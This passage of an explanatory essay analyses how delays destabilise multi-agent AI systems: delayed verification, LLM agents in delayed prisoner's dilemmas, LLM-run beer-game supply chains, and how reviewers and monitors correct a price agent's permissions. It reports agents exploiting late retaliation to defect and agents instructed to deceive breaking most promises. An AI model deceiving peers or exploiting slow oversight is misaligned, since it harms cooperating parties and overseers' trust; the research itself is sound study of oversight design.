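where a now stands for the share of the error that survives a round of discussion, and β (beta) is the verifier's gain.

The gain has a ceiling above which the error oscillates and grows. The ceiling is lowest when discussion removes almost none of the error by itself, so that a is close to 1. To find it, try a steady wave that advances by an angle θ (theta) each round, x(t) = e^(iθt). Substituting this gives

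e^(iδθ)·(1 − e^(iθ)) = β

The bracket has size 2·sin(θ/2) and an angle of −(π−θ)/2. Since β is an ordinary positive number, the delay term has to cancel that angle, so δθ = (π−θ)/2 and θ = π/(2δ+1). The ceiling is therefore

β = 2·sin(π/(4δ+2))

| Verification delay (rounds) | Highest stable gain | Length of a cycle at that gain (rounds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
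| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 |

The cycle lasts 4δ+2 rounds, which is what the fourfold rule gives when half a round is added to the delay. The half round is added because each correction acts as if it were spread over a whole round.

Suppose the agents' shared estimate of a price has been $40 too high for a while, and a verifier starts subtracting half of the error it sees each round. If the verifier sees the current error, the estimate is $20 too high after one round, $10 after two and $5 after three. If the verifier is two rounds behind, the estimate swings to $30 too low, then $22.50 too high, and settles slowly. With a five-round delay, the estimate swings to $90 too low and then $185 too high. At that delay, the verifier could subtract at most 28% of the observed error per round without making the swings grow.

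Discussion raises the limit when it helps to remove errors. With a delay of two rounds, the limit is 0.78 if half the error survives each round of discussion and 0.618 if nearly all of it does. The error pattern that fades most slowly sets the limit for the whole network. Adding agents that always hold the true value never lowers the limit, provided the other agents do not overshoot when they move toward their neighbours.

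Itkin used a simulated network of ten agents to test whether the ceiling still holds when the verifier's correction levels off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings first appeared at 1.017 times the predicted ceiling, the first gain he tested above it.

### When messages are late as well

If the agents' messages to one another are also late, the result depends on how the delay is divided between discussion and verification. When both have the same delay, the sum of their gains has to stay below the ceiling in the table.

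When discussion and verification have unequal delays, the total delay doesn't reliably predict stability. In one of Itkin's examples, discussion has a gain of 0.1 and verification a gain of 0.784. If both are one round late, the error shrinks by about 6% per round. If discussion is immediate and verification is two rounds late, the total delay is the same, but the error grows by about 6% per round.

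The error can still shrink when the delays are unequal. With immediate verification and messages two rounds late, the same equation makes the error roughly halve every round. In the earlier case, the error grows because the longer delay falls on the much stronger correction. If a company can speed up only one channel in such a group, it should usually choose the one that corrects most strongly.

### A rule imposed on language models

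Itkin had three language-model agents estimate the answers to eight numerical questions. In each round, a program with access to the true answer gave each agent a suggested estimate, equal to its current estimate minus half of its error from either the current round or five rounds earlier. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no knowledge of their own.

The delayed suggestion follows the same rule as the price example, so an agent that copied it exactly would overshoot. All six models' estimates went clearly past the truth in both directions more often with a delay of five rounds (58% to 100% of runs) than with no delay (0% to 4%). In five of the six models, the estimates also fluctuated significantly more with the delay. With Qwen3.6-35B, for example, the typical fluctuation was almost five times as large.

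This is good evidence that language models will pass on a delayed signal faithfully enough for it to cause overshoot. It is little evidence about ordinary verification, where no program computes the error and agents can disagree. The runs were also too short to show whether the swings would last, since 22 recorded rounds cover only about one cycle at this delay.

The September revision corrects several errors in the first version. The stored delays were one round longer than the delays the program had used, and Itkin withdrew his interpretation of a test meant to detect instability in the factual debates. He had not kept the models' raw responses, so nobody can check how often the program misread a number.

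### Four hundred factual questions

A larger study in the revised paper comes closer to real verification. Itkin drew 200 questions each from PsiloQA and TruthfulQA, two question sets that test whether models make things up. Three agents could change their answers over 48 rounds, while four others repeated fixed wrong answers. The verifier was another copy of the same model, given a short piece of evidence. It commented on either the agents' latest answers or their answers from five rounds earlier.

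Itkin wanted to know whether the share of wrong agents fluctuated more at the longer delay, but in the second half of the runs the agents declined to answer about 27% of the time on PsiloQA and 12% on TruthfulQA. An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so he calculated the range of results that every possible scoring of the missing values would allow. On a scale where the share of wrong agents runs from 0 to 1, the change in its standard deviation could lie anywhere between −0.21 and +0.21 for PsiloQA and between −0.14 and +0.13 for TruthfulQA. Both ranges include zero, so the results don't show whether the longer delay increased or reduced the fluctuation.

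A simpler measure, which Itkin added after seeing earlier results, counts only answers labelled wrong and treats abstentions as not wrong. The share of wrong answers barely changed with the delay, from 11.8% to 11.1% on PsiloQA and from 7.75% to 7.81% on TruthfulQA. Its standard deviation rose by 0.003 and 0.002 respectively, and the 95% intervals for both changes include zero and stay below 0.014. Itkin warns that this does not prove stability, and a language model rather than an independent person judged the answers that the automatic scorer could not resolve. But a strong oscillation between right and wrong answers would probably have shown up, so I read the result as mild evidence against one in this setting.

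Beliefs about facts are likely to oscillate less than price estimates, partly because an agent cannot overshoot the truth. Once it has dropped a false claim, there is nothing left to correct. Itkin proves for a simple model that an error that cannot go below zero dies out, however late the correction is, if nothing creates new errors.

A steady supply of new errors can, however, make delayed verification oscillate. Suppose one new false claim enters circulation each round, and a verifier removes as many as were circulating one round earlier, up to two. The number in circulation can then cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. A verifier without delay would hold it at 1, which is also the average over the cycle. The factual study had a steady source of falsehoods in its four stubborn agents, so the absence of overshoot alone cannot explain why it found no clear oscillation.

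Itkin is the only author of both papers, and neither contains a case in which agents with goals of their own began to oscillate because ordinary enforcement or verification was late. Other researchers could test the equations with a verifier that relies on real evidence. If late verification causes a swing near the stability limit, the swing should last about 4δ+2 rounds and lengthen by about four rounds for each round of added delay. There is no reason to expect random disagreement among agents to follow that pattern.

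In a chain of agents that handles each task only once, a check at the end can detect an error, but no agent remains to correct it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) compared checks after every handoff in such a chain with a single final check. The chain corrected 54.0% of errors with checks after every handoff, 26.3% with the final check and 26.6% with no checks. Even with the frequent checks, the next agent failed to pass on the correction in about a third of the cases caught. Corrections never travel back to an earlier agent, so the chain has no feedback loop for a delay to destabilise.

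## Delay between cooperating AI agents

Two agents can deter each other from behaving badly without an overseer if each responds to bad behaviour by doing the same back, but delay makes that response late. Suppose two companies each run an agent that collects prices from the same website, which slows down when both agents open pages too fast. Each agent does best when it goes fast and the other holds back, but both do better if both hold back than if both go fast.

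This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is cooperation and going fast is defection. With the usual payoffs, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so cooperation between selfish players depends on repetition. A well-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

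*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) used these payoffs to test how delay affects language models. In its continuous prisoner's dilemma, two agents play for 60 simulated seconds and can change their choice every second, but each choice takes a fixed time to reach a shared server. Until it arrives, it doesn't affect the scores and the other agent can't see it. A defection therefore goes unanswered for at least one full delay. If an agent decides to defect at second 10 and the delay is 5 seconds, the defection takes effect at second 15, and the other agent's retaliation takes effect at second 20 at the earliest.

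The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. They received the current state of the game, a time-stamped record of changes over the last 15 seconds, and the length of the delay. Their only goal was to maximise their own reward, and nothing in the instructions suggested exploiting the delay. A personality description made both agents highly agreeable and neurotic but not very conscientious. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten games at each delay from 0 to 20 seconds and measured the last 20 seconds of each game.

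With both models, mutual cooperation was most common without delay, least common at delays of 5 to 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 to 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. When mutual cooperation fell, exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose instead. With Claude Sonnet 4, exploitation took up about as much time at a 20-second delay as without delay, but in scattered episodes instead of long runs.

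### Late retaliation and broken chains

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the dip and recovery by two opposing effects. Delay postpones retaliation, which gives each agent a reason to defect. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent noticed that the other had not retaliated against its defection. It mistook the delay for patience and a wish to keep cooperating, so it chose to defect.

Delay can also prolong retaliation. The agents mostly played something close to tit-for-tat and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. By the time one agent retaliated, the other might already be cooperating again, so it would treat the retaliation as a new attack and retaliate in turn. The agents could take turns exploiting each other for a long time.

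According to Nishimoto and colleagues, when there is no delay, fear of immediate retaliation stops most of these chains from starting. With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, chains start easily and have time to continue. At 15 or 20 seconds, the incentive to defect is even stronger, but chains are rarer because replies take so long. Stability windows can produce the same pattern, but they require a natural rhythm and this explanation does not.

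Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, observed such a chain without any added delay. Two agents running on Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds, with a 10% chance in each round that a move was switched to its opposite. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test the other. After that, each tended to retaliate just as the other went back to cooperating, and from about round 20 both defected until the end.

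When agents with no special instructions about honesty could write to each other, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. But agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, so messages are a poor substitute for fast retaliation when the sender may be lying.

### A simple model and the length of the game

Nishimoto and colleagues checked their explanation with a model in which an agent plays tit-for-tat with probability p. Otherwise, it defects with probability αD, where D is the delay in seconds and α (alpha) sets how strongly delay increases defection. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, the model largely reproduced both the dip in cooperation and the rise and fall of exploitation.

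The model also shows where the recovery comes from. Suppose both agents start by cooperating. Each choice takes effect one delay after the state it responds to, so the game moves forward in steps as long as the delay. If q stands for αD, capped at 1, the probability that an agent is defecting after n steps is

q·(1 − pⁿ)

A longer delay raises q but lowers n, because fewer steps fit into the game. With α = 0.1, q reaches 1 at a delay of 10 seconds. Delays longer than that can't make the agents more inclined to defect and only leave less time for defection to spread, so cooperation recovers. In a longer game, pⁿ shrinks toward zero at every delay, and the recovery disappears. The table shows this for p = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

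| Delay (seconds) | Mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds of a 60-second game | The same in a 10-minute game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 39% | Below 1% |
| 15 | 56% | Below 1% |
| 20 | 66% | Below 1% |

The language models faced the same limit on time. With a 20-second delay, a defection can take effect at second 20 at the earliest and the retaliation at second 40. Any answer to the retaliation would take effect at second 60, when the game is over, so no chain of retaliation can form. The last 20 seconds contain only each agent's replies to the other's first choices. With a 5-second delay, the same 20 seconds come after at least eight steps. Cooperation may therefore have recovered at the longer delay only because the game ended before it had time to break down. Researchers could test this by giving every game the same number of delays, for example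 60 seconds at a 5-second delay and 240 seconds at a 20-second one.

The 15-second record may also have contributed. At a delay of 20 seconds, retaliation arrives after the defection that provoked it has dropped out of the record, so the agent can't see what the other is retaliating for. The recovery begins at a delay of 15 seconds, which is also the length of the record.

The amount of history shown can greatly change some models' behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, 59% with ten and 25% with 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. Nishimoto and colleagues used only one record length, so they could not separate its effect from that of the delay.

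### People cooperate less as reactions slow

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) had people play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. When players could switch at any moment, the median pair spent 89% of the time in mutual cooperation. The median fell to 25% when they could switch only once in each of eight equal steps, and to zero when they made a single choice for the whole minute. With free switching, the median player answered a defection within 0.62 seconds, so defecting gained very little. Most pairs kept cooperating until the last few seconds.

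In further sessions, the number of steps ranged from 2 to 60. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the steps became longer, and with two or four steps it hardly occurred. Friedman and Oprea derived a formula that fits these sessions well. If cooperation pays 10 and being exploited pays 0, the median share of time in mutual cooperation is

1 − √2·τ·x/(10 − y)

where x is the payoff for exploiting the other player, y the payoff for mutual defection and τ the reaction lag as a fraction of the game.

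On that scale, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 16.7, 10, 3.3 and 0. For a 60-second game, the formula gives 71% cooperation at a lag of 5 seconds, 41% at 10, 12% at 15 and none at 20. Nothing in the formula could make cooperation rise again at long delays.

The comparison with language models is loose because Friedman and Oprea averaged over the whole minute and their players knew how much time was left. Players in the stepped games also had to wait until the next step to respond to anything new, whereas the language models could change their actions every second and only the effects were delayed. But the human results support half of the proposed mechanism, that slow retaliation encourages defection.

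### Cooperation through deliberately late replies

Cooperation can in principle survive long delays if players are patient enough. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) proves this with strategies in which players deliberately wait before responding.

Suppose every move becomes visible within K periods. The players divide the game into K + 1 threads and rotate through them, one per period. If K is 2, periods 1, 4, 7 and so on form one thread, periods 2, 5, 8 and so on form another, and periods 3, 6, 9 and so on form the last. Players respond to a move only within its thread. By the time a thread comes round again, everyone has seen its previous move, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game without lag.

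The price is that punishment comes later, so the players have to care more about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor δ, which can stand for the chance that the game continues for another period. If players punish a defection by defecting forever, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 support cooperation when δ is at least 0.5. With K + 1 threads, the next move in a thread is K + 1 periods away, and the condition becomes

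δ^(K+1) ≥ 0.5

For a lag of 5 periods, δ must be at least 0.89, and for 20 periods at least 0.97. If one period lasts a second, the game's expected length must be about 2 seconds without a lag, 9 seconds with a lag of 5 periods, and 31 seconds with a lag of 20.

Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to random lags of any length under additional conditions. Waiting is especially useful with such lags because a player who responds at once may be reacting to something the other has not yet seen.

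The proof shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. It also assumes a game with no known end. In a 60-second game with a 20-second lag, each thread would contain at most three moves, so future payoffs would give players little reason to cooperate. Nishimoto and colleagues' agents had the time stamps needed for such a strategy, but nobody told them to use it. An experiment could test whether telling agents to wait improves cooperation.

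### Ten games, one personality and two older models

With only ten games per delay, the estimates are rough. If the share of mutual cooperation varies between games with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two delays has a 95% margin of error of about 28 points. Nishimoto and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no significance test. Chance is a less likely explanation because models from two companies showed the same pattern, though both played the same short game with the same record and personality.

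The agents' agreeable personality probably matters a great deal. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with the same payoffs and neutral instructions. It defected only when the other player had just exploited it. When they added one sentence telling it to maximise its own points, it almost always defected. Nishimoto and colleagues gave their agents nearly the same goal, so the agreeable personality may have kept them cooperating. Agents that always defect would show no dip in cooperation, because they would not cooperate at any delay.

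GPT-5-mini's usual behaviour is consistent with this. Across the cooperation games in Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, it cooperated 6.3% of the time, and only 10.5% of the time after the other player had just cooperated. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 71.5%.

Affonso also found large changes between generations of models. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest Flash model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated after only 0.3% of the other player's defections. Between two such agents, a single defection would probably end cooperation permanently instead of starting a chain, and a long delay would only postpone that outcome.

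Measuring the last 20 seconds creates another problem if the agents know when the game ends. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and never in the last. With a 20-second delay, a decision made in the last 20 seconds never takes effect, so an agent could switch to defection at the end without changing the results, as it would if there were no delay.

Agents may also respond differently to simulated time than to real time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that language models closed more than 95% of deals when a negotiation had a limited number of turns, but far fewer when the limit was in real time. Nishimoto and colleagues' agents could read the time in their instructions, but agents in a live system may not be able to.

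As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The nearest evidence comes from games with real response times. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures how readily models deceive each other, found only a weak link between a model's response time and its results, and the link was inconsistent in direction. Slower models also differ from faster ones in other ways, so this comparison can neither confirm nor rule out a dip at moderate delays. In the shooting games of *ROAR* (2026), every model tested scored lower on average when the game did not wait for its decisions, especially in cooperative tasks. Teammates in those tasks share a goal, so delay can damage cooperation even when nobody gains by defecting.

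### Why fewer chains need not mean more safety

The incentive to defect keeps growing with delay, even where Nishimoto and colleagues found that cooperation had recovered. Compared with mutual cooperation, an agent that switches permanently to defection against a tit-for-tat player gains 2 points a second until the retaliation takes effect and loses 2 points a second afterwards. Switching therefore raises its score if less than two delays remain. In a 60-second game with a 5-second delay, that is true only in the last 10 seconds. With a 20-second delay, it is true in the last 40, which is almost from the first moment a defection can take effect. The agents cooperated more than these incentives suggest, but a less agreeable agent might not.

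The rate of mutual cooperation also doesn't show who bears the loss. Each second of exploitation lowers the pair's combined score by only one point, from 6 to 5. If two agents take turns exploiting each other for 20 seconds, each loses 10 points. If one exploits the other for all 20 seconds, it gains 40 points and its victim loses 60. Both cases have the same rate of mutual cooperation, but a long delay makes the one-sided case possible because the victim cannot respond in time. A company that slowed the messages between its agents to break up chains of retaliation could end up with fewer but worse conflicts.

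When agents can't respond to each other quickly, cooperation may need to depend on something other than retaliation. *CoopEval* compared four ways to sustain cooperation between language models and found that contracts and mediators worked best. Contracts make payments depend on the outcome, and mediators decide on the players' behalf. Repeated play worked much less well when agents kept changing partners. A contract can still deter a defection that the other agent notices late, if someone eventually detects it and enforces the payment.

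## Correcting again before the last correction has taken effect

In the chains of retaliation, each agent answered a move that the other had already taken back. An overseer makes a similar mistake when it corrects a problem, sees no improvement because the correction has not taken effect yet, and corrects again. The corrections then take effect together and push the system past its target. Programs make the same mistake when they resend requests that a busy server has only delayed. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares correcting again too soon to a restaurant guest who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first has not come and he is still hungry.

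### The beer game

Sterman studied the mistake with the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships goods to the next stage down and decides how much to order from the next stage up. In a common version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, the shipment takes another two, and the factory needs three weeks to produce. Players pay for each unit in stock and twice as much for each unit they owe a customer. They see only their own stock and incoming orders, so only the retailer knows what consumers buy.

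Orders in the game usually swing more than consumer demand, and the swings grow from stage to stage toward the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, and researchers often measure it by dividing the variance of a stage's orders by the variance of consumer demand.

Sterman, who published the study in 1989, explained his players' orders with a simple rule. A player orders enough to replace expected sales, then adjusts for any gap in stock and for the supply line, meaning goods ordered but not yet received. The players gave the supply line far too little weight. Most also blamed outside events for swings their own orders had caused. An overseer who made the same mistake would look for the fault in the AI system rather than in their own corrections.

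Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told players how demand was distributed and removed other ordinary causes of the swings, such as price changes and reasons to order in batches. The swings remained, and neglect of the supply line again explained part of them.

### Ordering the same 20 units three times

Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day, wants 40 in stock, and receives each order three days after placing it. One night 20 units spoil. Each morning the shop orders the usual 10 plus however many its stock is short of 40. If it doesn't count the replacements already on the way, it orders the missing 20 units three times before the first replacements arrive, instead of once.

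| Day | Stock, ignoring pending orders | Order | Stock, counting pending orders | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 11 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 13 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 18 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The first shop never recovers. Its stock keeps swinging between 20 and 80, with a full cycle every 11 days.

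Counting part of the supply line helps in proportion. Let x be the shortfall in stock, k the gain (the share of the shortfall the shop tries to close each day) and c the share of surplus pending orders that it counts. As long as orders stay above zero, the shortfall from day 4 on follows

x(t+1) = (1 − ck)·x(t) − (1 − c)k·x(t−2)

The counted share of the correction works as if there were no delay, and the rest works late. If k is at most 1 and c is above one half, the absolute values of the two coefficients sum to less than 1, so the swings die out. This holds for any delivery time, because a longer one only replaces x(t−2) with an older value. With the three-day delivery and k = 1, the shop needs to count at least 29%. At 34%, its stock would overshoot to 62, drop to 27, and then rise to 52.

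Suppose sales rise permanently to 12 a day, and the shop counts all its pending orders but still treats 10 as its usual daily order. Its stock settles 6 units short, because it keeps relying on pending orders that only cover the extra sales. To avoid this, the shop has to update its forecast, which makes orders swing again. If the forecast moves a fifth of the way toward each day's sales, and the shop aims to cover three days of forecast sales, one extra sale raises that day's order by 1.6 units. When demand is random, the variance of orders is then about 2.6 times the variance of demand. With no delay to cover, the ratio would be 1.

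### How much of the supply line language models count

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, put language models in charge of all four stages of a beer game with an import port. Each chain ran for 40 days on each of 10 demand series. The agents knew the distribution of demand, and their instructions listed the goods on the way. Joo and colleagues used the orders to estimate how much of the supply line each model counted and how quickly it closed gaps in stock. They compared the models with Sterman's players, and the costs with those of an order-up-to rule, which keeps stock plus pending orders at a fixed level.

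| Who orders | Share of supply line counted | Share of a stock gap closed per period | Extra cost in normal weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 13–28% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 18–25% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 14–25% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 27% | 6–8% | 77% |
| Sterman's players (average) | 34% | 26% | Not comparable |

In normal weather, the orders of all four models, even Sonnet's, varied less than consumer demand at every stage. Sonnet took little account of stock already on the way, but it reacted so weakly to gaps that the delay did little harm, which is the usual tradeoff between gain and delay. The main downside was that Sonnet held more stock.

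The weakness showed when a storm warning preceded a three-day port closure. Sonnet's importer ordered about two extra units a day during the closure, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. On average over all outcomes, the warning raised the Sonnet chain's cost by 169 units, compared with 17 to 62 for the others. With only four models, this is weak evidence that undercounting caused the loss, but the extra orders are a clear example of correcting again before earlier orders could arrive.

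A chain can amplify swings even if every stage is stable. A single player with Sterman's averages would settle down after a shock, according to the equation above adjusted for a four-period delay. But when Joo and colleagues ran four such players in a row, the variance of the retailer's orders was 0.75 times the variance of demand, and this ratio rose to 3.76 for the factory's orders.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found undercounting in every condition they tested. They ran each type of chain 32 times, with 20 periods per run, using DeepSeek and GPT models, and told the agents the distribution of demand. Unlike in Joo and colleagues' chains, the swings grew toward the factory. Replacing one upstream agent with a model that reasons better lowered that stage's costs but raised the whole chain's costs.

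We can learn little from these simulations about the size of human swings. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran nine published experiments, including Croson and Donohue's, with language models and found that the models often reproduced an effect but not the spread of human answers. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the median order variance was 19 for a DeepSeek chain and 20 for one set of human teams. The averages were 39 and 8,434, with the human average so high because a few teams lost control completely.

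### Agents that differ from run to run

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, May 2026) reports a different kind of instability. Agents played the same 25-week beer game 30 times, and costs varied between runs even though demand and instructions were identical. Chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 3,927 on average and 8,644 in the worst run. Chains run by Qwen-3 4B cost 1,585 on average, 77% less than the average for student teams, and 2,847 in the worst run.

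Orders differed more between runs at stages closer to the factory, and also in later weeks. This happened even when consumers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it. A small difference in an early order changes stock and pending deliveries, and the agents then react to those changes.

Long and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by sampling each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the runs still varied widely. They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy. They list neglecting pending inventory as one of the errors, but did not measure how much this error contributed.

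Capping each agent's total spending lowered the Qwen chain's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. The cap limits how many orders can pile up, even if the agent doesn't keep track of them. Training the model on feedback from the whole chain worked better still, with an average cost of 952 and a worst-run cost of 1,353. Training each agent only on its own stage's costs made the chain perform worse than it did without training.

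Showing agents more information has had mixed results. In Jiang and colleagues' study, revealing every stage's stock and backlog reduced the variance of orders, but agents in that condition also had instructions to make "globally optimal decisions", which may explain part of the improvement. Long and colleagues found that data on stock and pending deliveries helped little and often made the swings worse. An agent can see a pending correction without giving it the right weight, so it is safer to have a program subtract it.

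### Delay or ordering in bursts?

The largest amplification at the retailer comes from *MANGO Arena* (Amar, November 2026), a pilot in which small language models ran a four-company supply chain. An order normally arrived three periods after an agent placed it, and consumers bought about 12 units per period, give or take 3. Amar tested three models and two fixed rules, each in six 12-period games, three of which included a fire at the supplier.

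| Who orders | Variance of retailer's orders ÷ variance of demand | Decisions to order nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: order exactly what customers ordered | 1 | 0–6% |
| Rule: standard order-up-to policy with forecasts | 6–7 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7–8 | 15–19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12–13 | 52–60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17–25 | 39–47% |

The first rule produced no amplification at the retailer despite the three-period delay, so delay alone does not cause it. Delay can add amplification when a company forecasts demand and orders enough to cover the wait, as in the second rule. The second rule's ratio is higher than the 2.6 in the shop example, possibly because one oversized order at the start can account for most of the variance in only 12 orders.

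Amar attributes most of the language models' amplification to ordering in bursts. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Switching between ordering nothing and ordering something accounts for about 87% of the variance in this sequence, and the order sizes account for the rest. GLM skipped orders about as rarely as the standard rule did, and its retailer amplified demand about as much as the rule's, which fits Amar's explanation. The agents also mentioned incoming shipments in their stated reasons, so they did not simply overlook them.

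But delay can also cause bursts. The shop that ignores its pending orders also orders nothing on 6 of every 11 days, because it has to work off the surplus. So we can't tell from the share of empty orders how much of the range from 7 to 25 is due to each cause. Running the same agents without delay would help, since any bursts that remain should come from a habit of ordering in large lots rather than from neglected deliveries.

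The exact ratios also deserve little weight. When Amar repeated games with the same demand, the ratio further up the chain changed by a factor of as much as 17. The retailer's ratio was steadier, averaging 10.5 and 12.1 in Luna's two sets of games with a fire. Steady demand also inflates the ratios. Relative to its average, demand in Joo and colleagues' chains had at least 6.7 times the variance of demand in Amar's, so the same relative swings in orders would give a much smaller ratio in Joo and colleagues' chains.

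### The Smith predictor

Control engineers count pending corrections with a design called the Smith predictor. It runs a model of the system next to the real one and calculates two values from the corrections made so far. One, y₀, is where the system would be if every correction had worked at once. The other, yₙ, is where it should be now, given the delay. If y is the measured value, the controller responds to

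y − yₙ + y₀

The difference y₀ − yₙ is the expected effect of corrections that have not yet taken effect. For a shop's stock, this is the surplus on order, so a shop that counts its whole supply line is already using a Smith predictor. *Bullwhip effect attenuation in supply chain management via control-theoretic tools* (2019) applies the predictor explicitly to inventories.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) shows that if the predictor's model and assumed delay are exact, the delay no longer affects whether the loop is stable, although corrections still arrive late. For the price agent with a four-hour reaction delay, the gain normally has to stay below 0.39 per hour, but with an exact predictor the loop would be stable at any gain.

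If the assumed delay is wrong, the predictor stops counting a correction before its effect shows in the data, or keeps counting it afterwards. Wafi derives a limit on the error in the assumed delay for systems that settle on their own, and the same argument works for the price agent. The loop is certain to be stable if the error is smaller than 1/k, where k is again the gain per hour. At a gain of 2 per hour, the limit is half an hour.

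The exact limits are somewhat wider. If the overseer assumes a delay of four hours, the true delay must lie between 3.26 and 4.75 hours. If the company cut the enforcement delay to three hours without updating the predictor, traffic would start to swing. At a gain of 0.25 per hour, an error of almost four hours in the assumed delay, in either direction, would be harmless.

Varying delays are a problem for the same reason. According to *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems*, the Smith predictor assumes a constant delay and may do worse when the delay changes a lot. In supply chains, Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, found that estimating delivery times is itself a cause of the bullwhip effect.

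The price agent's loop better tolerates errors about how strong a correction is. It remains stable at any delay if corrections are up to twice as strong as the model assumes. This is the same limit as for counting half of the supply line, because an overseer who expects half the true effect counts half of the effect still to come. If corrections are weaker than assumed, the loop settles more slowly.

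*Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) explains that the Smith predictor cannot stabilise an unstable system, meaning one in which problems grow on their own. Unlike the predictor, the formula given earlier for growing problems also multiplies the old reading by how much the problem has grown since.

### Tightening permissions twice

Suppose a change to the price agent's permissions takes two days to show on the reviewer's dashboard. On Monday the dashboard shows 140 requests an hour, and the reviewer removes enough sites to cut traffic by 40. On Tuesday it still shows 140, so the reviewer concludes the restriction was too weak and removes enough sites to cut another 40. Wednesday's figure is 100, which looks like success, but Thursday's is 60. If the reviewer restores 40 on Thursday and, seeing no change, another 40 on Friday, the dashboard shows 140 again by Sunday.

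The reviewer could prevent this by keeping a list of pending changes, with the expected effect of each and the day it should appear. On Tuesday, the reviewer subtracts the pending drop of 40 from the reading of 140, gets 100, and leaves the permissions alone. If Wednesday's figure is still 140, the first restriction has failed, perhaps because the agent found the same prices on other sites, and a second restriction makes sense.

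The reviewer also has to remove each change from the list on the day it was expected to take effect, even if it had no effect. Otherwise the reviewer keeps waiting for a correction that will never happen. If an automated monitor can also restrict the agent, it and the reviewer need to share the list, since each could otherwise correct the same surplus without knowing that the other had already done so.

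Waiting to see the effect of one correction before making another makes sense only when overcorrection does harm. If the agent has access to a system it should never touch, blocking that access a second time does no harm, so the reviewer doesn't need to wait.

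## Human review delays and waiting periods before action

The reviewer of the price agent's permissions sees only traffic that has already reached the websites, so every extra hour of review delays the correction by an hour. Holding an action before it takes effect lets the reviewer prevent harm, as long as the hold lasts for the whole reaction delay. If the hold ends sooner, the company has delayed the action and the correction still comes late.

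A hold also delays the agent's own corrections. If the price agent detects that it is overloading a website and requests permission to slow down, a 30-minute hold prolongs the overload by 30 minutes. When an agent steers something continuously, the hold adds delay to its feedback loop and can make the loop oscillate. Companies should therefore usually exempt actions that only stop or slow the agent from holds.

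### A hold that ends just before the review

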